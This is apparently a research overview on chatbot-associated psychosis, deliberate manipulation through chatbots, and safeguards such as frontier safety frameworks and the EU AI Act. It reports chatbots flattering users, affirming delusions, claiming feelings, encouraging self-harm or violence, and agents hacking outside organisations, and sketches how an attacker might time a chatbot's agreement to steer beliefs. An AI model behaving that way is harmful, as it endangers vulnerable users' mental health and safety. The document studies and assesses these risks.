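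| What the notes described | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis that chatbot use seemed to have worsened or set off | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral use of a chatbot | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The 28 patients in the first group are 0.013% of the total, or about one in 7,700. The total includes everyone who came for any kind of mental health care, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher.

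The raters also judged the chatbot's role, using four categories that the psychiatrist John Torous and two colleagues had proposed. The chatbot was an amplifier, which worsened existing symptoms, in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, and a catalyst, which set off new symptoms, in only three. That leaves one case for the fourth category, co-author, in which the chatbot helps to develop the delusion. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, says people in a first episode might be so vulnerable because they do not yet understand what is happening to them and are "hungry for answers".

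The true number could well be higher. As Lee (2026) points out in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a patient's chatbot use gets into the records only if somebody asks about it and writes it down. Few doctors would have thought to ask in 2023. The search would also have missed people who never sought treatment or who went to another hospital.

The records can't show that chatbots caused anyone's psychosis. People who are becoming ill often sleep little, withdraw from their friends and pursue an idea obsessively, all of which could lead them to spend more time with a chatbot. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Age could explain the high share of first episodes, since psychosis often begins in early adulthood and young people use chatbots more. The raters also relied on other doctors' notes and an unvalidated rating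 system.

Psychiatric News reports that 24 of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this timing with the model's sycophancy. If cases had been spread evenly over the period, about 16 would have appeared after the release. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and the news stories of 2025 gave doctors more reason to ask about chatbot use, so the timing is only weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to the cases.

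A Danish study of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients also found that the main harm was worsened delusions, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). It identified 38 affected patients, about one in 1,400. The rate is higher than at Vanderbilt, but the Danish count also included other problems, such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that Torous expected a wave of such patients at his hospital in Boston, and that it never came. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but most of them may have been ill for other reasons. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, so one would expect about 200,000 new cases a year among that many users even if chatbots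 had no effect.

### Patients who had never been ill

A few case reports describe people who became psychotic for the first time while using a chatbot. In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), Klaus Munkholm and Søren Dinesen Østergaard describe a man in his twenties who used ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then began to discuss deeply personal matters with it. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and he did not use drugs.

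Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that his new method for predicting the stock market would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them. He went into a psychiatric ward voluntarily, though staff later gave him sedatives against his will. Seven months after leaving he had no symptoms and was working full time.

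This kind of case best supports the view that a chatbot can start a delusion, because it rules out several of the usual explanations. But a first episode of bipolar disorder, which often begins at about this age in people who have seemed well, remains possible. Mania might then have driven the intense chatbot use instead of resulting from it.

Other cases have more possible causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The patient in *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) had a drug-induced psychosis at the same time.

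Doctors often explain a first psychosis as the result of a trigger acting on an existing vulnerability. The University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* lists a strong drug, a breakup and a death as typical triggers, and suggests that a chatbot that reinforces negative thoughts could be a new one. On this view, the chatbot and the person's vulnerability may cause the delusion together. The same conversations might be harmless to most people but trigger psychosis in someone who is grieving and has not slept for three days.

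### What deluded users and their chatbots wrote

Doctors' notes rarely record what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, one of whom had died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Some people volunteered through a survey, others came through the Human Line Project, and several had already appeared in the news. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

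The researchers drew up a list of 28 features and had a Gemini model check every message for them. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters about 78% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.
- The chatbot was sycophantic in more than 70% of its messages. In 37.5%, it told users that they or their ideas had great significance.
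- It presented itself as having feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of its messages.
- After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next few messages.
- Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

About half of the users had a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether AI was conscious. One user started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of one of the characters.

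The chatbots also handled crises badly. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. When users wrote about hurting others, the chatbots discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in up to a third.

Moore and colleagues chose logs that contained delusions and had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether these chatbots were more sycophantic than those of ordinary users, many of whom also receive a lot of praise. The correlations also don't show whether the user or the chatbot was leading. A romantic message may prolong a conversation, or people may become romantic when they already intend to talk for hours.

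### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon posted examples of its absurd flattery. In one widely shared example, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT praised them for standing up for themselves. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

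OpenAI later explained that it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the part of the training that limited sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to decide measured sycophancy. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

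The episode is good evidence for the first part of Dohnány and colleagues' loop, in which training on people's approval makes a chatbot agree too much. It is much weaker evidence that chatbots produce delusions. The update lasted only a few days, and nobody has published a count of people it harmed. The surge in spiralism had begun before the update, and GPT-4o was already known for sycophancy.

### How later models respond

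Newer models do better in tests, but not reliably well. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Network, 2026), Shen and colleagues sent messages with and without psychotic symptoms to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had written them. All three versions often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic messages. GPT-5 did better than the free version, which most people use. This matters because people at risk of psychosis may be poorer than average and less likely to pay for a better model.

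*New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a broader test from August 2026. Researchers ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots, using profiles of users with psychosis, mania, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, and found that chatbots could still reinforce harmful patterns of thought.

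These conversations lasted at most ten turns. The typical conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs was similarly short, at 14 messages, but those users had hundreds of conversations over several months. A chatbot that handles a strange message well on the first day may handle it worse after the user has spent weeks shaping its replies. About 12% of the conversations in the logs were with GPT-5, and Moore and colleagues found that sycophancy and delusions continued in those conversations too.

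### Could someone do this on purpose?

If chatbots can make a few people delusional by accident, someone might try to do it deliberately. *Manipulating minds*, by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, examines this risk for RAND, an American think tank. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that RAND found 49 documented cases of AI-induced psychosis, most of them in people with earlier mental health conditions. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, RAND concluded that attacks in the near future would probably have limited effects and were unlikely to reach people in key security jobs. It was more concerned that someone might target particular people or use more advanced AI.

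An attacker's first problem would be that very few people seem to be susceptible. Suppose a chatbot could induce a delusion in one person in a thousand, which is probably too high. If the attacker somehow got 50 chosen officials to talk to it for weeks, the chance of affecting at least one of them would be about 5%. A company that runs a chatbot could improve its odds by searching conversations for users who already seem paranoid or sleepless and having the chatbot agree with them more. But it couldn't choose who those users were, and few of them would be officials.

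The attacker would also have little control over what people came to believe. The patients and users described here believed in a false universe, a secret resistance movement, messages from a dead brother and faster-than-light travel, ideas that came largely from their own lives and interests. Sycophancy reinforces whatever the user already leans toward, so the most sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model led half of its users to the truth.

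A chatbot that argued for a chosen belief would lose much of the loop's effect, because the user would no longer be hearing their own ideas. It might do better by agreeing enthusiastically when the user moved toward that belief and coolly at other times. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary similarly steered which squares people chose by timing its rewards. Nobody seems to have tested whether this could lead a person to a particular delusion, and no ethics committee would allow the experiment.

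An attacker who managed to induce a delusion might still be unable to use the person afterwards. People will sometimes act on what a chatbot tells them when it fits what they believe, as Torres did when he followed his chatbot's advice on drugs and family, and as spiralists did when they ran errands for their personas. But a delusion by definition resists correction, so the person might not listen if the attacker changed the plan. Psychosis also makes people disorganised and easy to notice. Within about two months, the student who thought he could save Europe from tariffs had alarmed the people around him and was in hospital.

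Someone who only wanted to ruin a particular person's life would not need to control the delusion. But the victim would still have to be vulnerable and choose to confide in the chatbot for weeks, and the attacker could not reliably predict whether the attempt would work.

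## Which safeguards work against which kind of manipulation?

Flashing video has the simplest safeguard of any technique that can alter a person's mental state, a limit on how often it flashes. Guidelines from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, allow no more than three flashes in any second unless the flashes are small or faint. British and Japanese broadcasters follow similar limits. The *Pokémon* explosion flashed about 12 times a second, four times the limit. Software can check a video against these limits before anyone watches it, whether an animator or an AI model made it.

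Limits on flashing images in broadcasts can't stop a stranger from sending one to someone with epilepsy, as happened to Kurt Eichenwald. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 therefore made it a crime to send such images with intent to harm.

Regulators could write a precise limit on flashes because the danger depends on a few things they can measure, such as speed, brightness and size. Nobody has found similar measurements for conversation. A limit on appeals to guilt, for example, might achieve little, since Akbulut and colleagues found that a chatbot could use many more manipulative cues without persuading many more people.

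### Changing what the model does

Developers can train a model to refuse manipulative requests. This can work, as GPT-5.2 showed by mostly declining to promote conspiracy theories. But a refusal protects people only from the model that refuses. When ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operators apparently used other tools. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain their copy to stop refusing.

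An accuracy rule is more selective. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, it weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories far more than its case against them. It is probably the best-tested safeguard inside a model, but it is less effective against true facts chosen to mislead, and a dishonest operator will leave it out unless the model's developer enforces it.

Experimental evidence also supports making models less sycophantic. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people talk to either a sycophantic chatbot or a less agreeable one about personal conflicts. Those who talked to the sycophantic one became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a company that reduces sycophancy may lose customers.

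Long conversations are harder to make safe. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. Two months later it reported that clinicians had found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. The model's replies improved, but this doesn't show how many users became less ill.

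### Google's threshold and OpenAI's decision

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a point at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

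If a model reaches the level, Google's rules require safeguards against misuse, which might include further training, monitoring and checks on users. Staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before Google releases the model to the public. Google recommends only moderately strong protection against model theft, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

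Google leaves itself considerable discretion. It may judge that a release adds little risk if equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

The level is also hard to test for. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google bases its tests on Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, which for ethical reasons could not cause serious harm. Counting manipulative cues before release would be cheaper than running a large experiment each time, but the cues do not yet predict well enough how much people change. Google plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents next.

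OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on such risks, made persuasion one of four tracked categories, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it. A tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed. The last is a likely candidate, since most of the persuasion that researchers have measured takes at least a conversation and can fade or be corrected.

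OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI did not even keep persuasion as a research topic under the framework.

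In May 2026, OpenAI again listed harmful manipulation as a risk, but in a different document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet European and Californian rules, classes manipulation as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The framework sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three, but not for manipulation. OpenAI says that monitoring after release often suits manipulation better than testing beforehand.

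This has some merit, because influence operations depend on accounts, audiences and coordination, which a test of the model alone will miss. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services. It has also set no threshold at which a test result for manipulation would block a model's release, although its general policy forbids releasing any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

### The European Union's ban

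Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
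4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Loneliness is not on that list, though the first ban can still cover systems that manipulate lonely people.

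The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. According to the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, how harms add up, and how vulnerable the victims are. Banned systems include a toy that keeps children playing by encouraging increasingly dangerous challenges, and a therapy chatbot that exploits people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Freshfields, a law firm, mentions a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pass as a friend or relative.

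Ordinary persuasion remains legal. An AI system may appeal to people's emotions if it is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information. A music service may detect a listener's mood and choose songs to match, as long as it doesn't play too many depressing ones. The guidelines also exempt misleading statements that a model makes by mistake, if the provider has warned users that this can happen.

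The harm condition excludes much of the manipulation that researchers have measured. A companion app that manipulates someone into talking for another minute and a half is unlikely to have done them significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling voters could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. To act against a company that slightly influenced a million voters, a regulator would have to argue that the small effects on individuals added up to significant harm.

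Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring the provider or user of a purposefully manipulative system to intend significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban can apply without such intent, unless the manipulation was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also reads the guidelines as not requiring a person to intend to deceive.

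The wording of the Act favours the broader reading, because it covers techniques with the "objective or effect" of distorting behaviour. A rule that required intent to harm would be nearly useless against sycophancy, since OpenAI presumably did not want GPT-4o to encourage delusions. The guidelines can't settle the dispute, because the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) calls them non-binding and leaves the authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

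Breaking Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover (Pingen, 2025). But by early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a penalty for manipulation. Much of the enforcement falls to national authorities, and many countries have been slow. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

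On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A week before the powers took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The first test of these rules concerns hacking, not manipulation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations.

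### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Psychological inoculation, named after vaccination, means showing people a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explaining how it works before they meet the real thing. Lu and colleagues (2023) pooled experiments on inoculation and found that it made people rate misinformation as less credible (d = 0.36). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average inoculated person would be more sceptical than about 64% of uninoculated people.

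Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) tested the method outside the laboratory by showing short videos as advertisements to about 5.4 million YouTube users. The videos covered emotional language and false dichotomies, which present two choices as if there were no others. Within a day, some viewers saw a question asking them to identify a technique in a headline. They answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often than a control group. This gain is small, but the videos are cheap to show to millions of people.

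The measure was whether people could recognise a technique, and they may recognise one without resisting it. Rory McPhedran and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring behaviour by using a simulated social media feed. Inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation by 50.5%, compared with 25% for labels that marked posts as false. The protection varied from post to post.

Inoculation wears off. In experiments, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that texts and videos could protect people for about a month, while the effect of games faded faster. Reminders slowed the decline. Language models can write the material, so new versions should be quick to produce. In a study by Mitchell Linegar and colleagues (2024), model-written warnings reduced belief in election myths for at least a week among both Democrats and Republicans.

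Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people better judges or just makes them trust everything less. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed several experiments with games and found that people mostly just became less trusting. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) analysed a larger set of 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical in general. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but the disagreement is a good reason to test people on true statements as well as false ones.

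It is less clear that inoculation would work against a persuasive chatbot. Most of these experiments used headlines or posts with a recognisable trick. The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Someone who has learned to notice emotional language may find nothing suspicious in a list of statistics.

### Time to change one's mind

Cooling-off periods let buyers cancel after the salesman has gone. In the United States, people who buy something at their front door usually have three business days to do so. Sovern (2014) examined this protection when it had existed for about 40 years and found that only about 1% of customers cancelled after receiving written notice of this right.

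Some of the other 99% were presumably happy with what they had bought, so this does not prove that the rule failed. But few people read such notices, and buyers have to act to use the rule, so status quo bias favors the seller. A law that voided the sale unless the buyer confirmed it three days later would make the same bias work against the seller, but it would also annoy buyers who wanted the product.

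A waiting period should help most where persuasion fades or the persuader needs a quick answer. It is less promising for someone who talks to the same chatbot every night, because the pressure resumes before the period ends. It also can't help a voter, who can't withdraw a ballot once it is cast.

### Knowing that the speaker is a machine

Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to disclose that they are AI, Yicai reports. This protects people from some kinds of deception. The Zurich bots could not have posed as a trauma counsellor if every comment had been labelled as AI, and a crowd of fake accounts is less persuasive when everyone can see that it is fake.

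Labels protect people much less against argument. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy and told some of them that an AI had written the text. Nearly everyone believed the label, but it didn't detectably change how much the messages shifted their views. Tomaino's experiments suggest that people argue back less when they think they are talking to AI. Criminals and foreign propagandists are also unlikely to label their bots.

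### Friends, relatives and honest counts

One dissenter greatly weakened the pressure to conform in Asch's experiments, and a student whom Lofland and Stark described broke with his sect for the sake of his wife, so friends and relatives are a plausible defence against manipulation by AI too. But no one seems to have tested whether a relative can talk a person out of a belief a chatbot has reinforced, or what the relative should say. Someone who calls the chatbot a fraud might drive the user back to it.

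Accurate information about what other people think could help against false majorities. Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim (2016) found that people were more willing to discuss climate change when they knew that others shared their concern. A reliable opinion poll might therefore encourage people whom a crowd of bots had silenced. But people can also learn from an accurate poll that they really are in a minority.

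### Finding fake accounts

To find fake accounts that work together, platforms compare what accounts post, when they post it and which accounts they promote. Identical messages used to be an easy clue, but language models now word each message differently. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer (2023) found 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The researchers could identify them because the accounts had posted the model's refusals, which began with phrases about being an AI language model. The detection software the researchers tried could not tell these accounts from human ones.

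People don't do much better. In an experiment by Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues (2024), participants knew they were talking online with a mixture of people and bots, but correctly identified which were which only 42% of the time.

Investigators can still look for signs of common control. A hundred accounts that write differently may all join in the same week or promote the same obscure website. An operator can hide these signs too, but only by making the accounts act less in unison, which makes them look less like a crowd. Detection therefore hinders large operations more than small ones. It is least likely to catch a dozen patiently run fake accounts in a local group, where that number might be enough to look like a crowd.

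### Objections

Adults may reasonably ask why a company or a government should decide how a chatbot talks to them. The usual reply is that many safeguards target methods people have had no chance to accept, since nobody can agree to a goal they don't know about. That reply doesn't cover users who know that a companion flatters them and want it to continue, as many of GPT-4o's admirers did. A setting that users can change would respect that choice, but someone who is becoming psychotic may be in no condition to make it.

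Safeguards can also suppress useful persuasion. A model that never tried to change anyone's mind could not talk people out of conspiracy theories or urge a man with chest pains to call an ambulance. Even an appeal to fear can be useful, since the man may need to feel afraid. Rules that require accuracy and prohibit hidden goals block less useful persuasion than a ban on all persuasion would.

However, an accuracy rule makes the developer a judge of what is true. This is harmless for questions like the shape of the Earth, but on a disputed economic policy, the model could pass the developer's bias on to millions of people who trust it, which is the kind of persuasion the rule was meant to prevent. The model could instead present the main evidence on both sides of such questions, although someone still has to decide which questions are disputed.

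Another objection to monitoring is that a company has to scan private conversations to look for delusions or influence operations. The same scan would show it which users are easiest to influence.

### What nobody has tested

No trial has shown that any safeguard reduces the number of people who develop delusions. Such a trial would have to be very large. If one user in 10,000 developed delusions each year and a safeguard halved that rate, a year-long trial with 100,000 people in each group would have about ten cases without the safeguard and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only a company with many millions of users could run a large enough trial, for instance by introducing a safeguard in some regions before others.

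The evidence on long relationships with chatbots is also thin. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a four-week trial with 981 people, and those who used a chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But the participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Forced breaks and time limits are popular proposals, but no one knows whether they would help or mainly distress people who were already attached.

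Researchers have also not tested any defence against AI-led movements or hypnosis by chatbots. This gap is less worrying because there is so little evidence that either works.

The company that runs the chatbot is harder to guard against because it writes the hidden instructions, controls the training and does most of the monitoring. After Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025, its maker, xAI, began to publish the instructions it gives the chatbot. Outsiders can check these instructions for a hidden goal, but they can't see a goal that the company has trained into the model.
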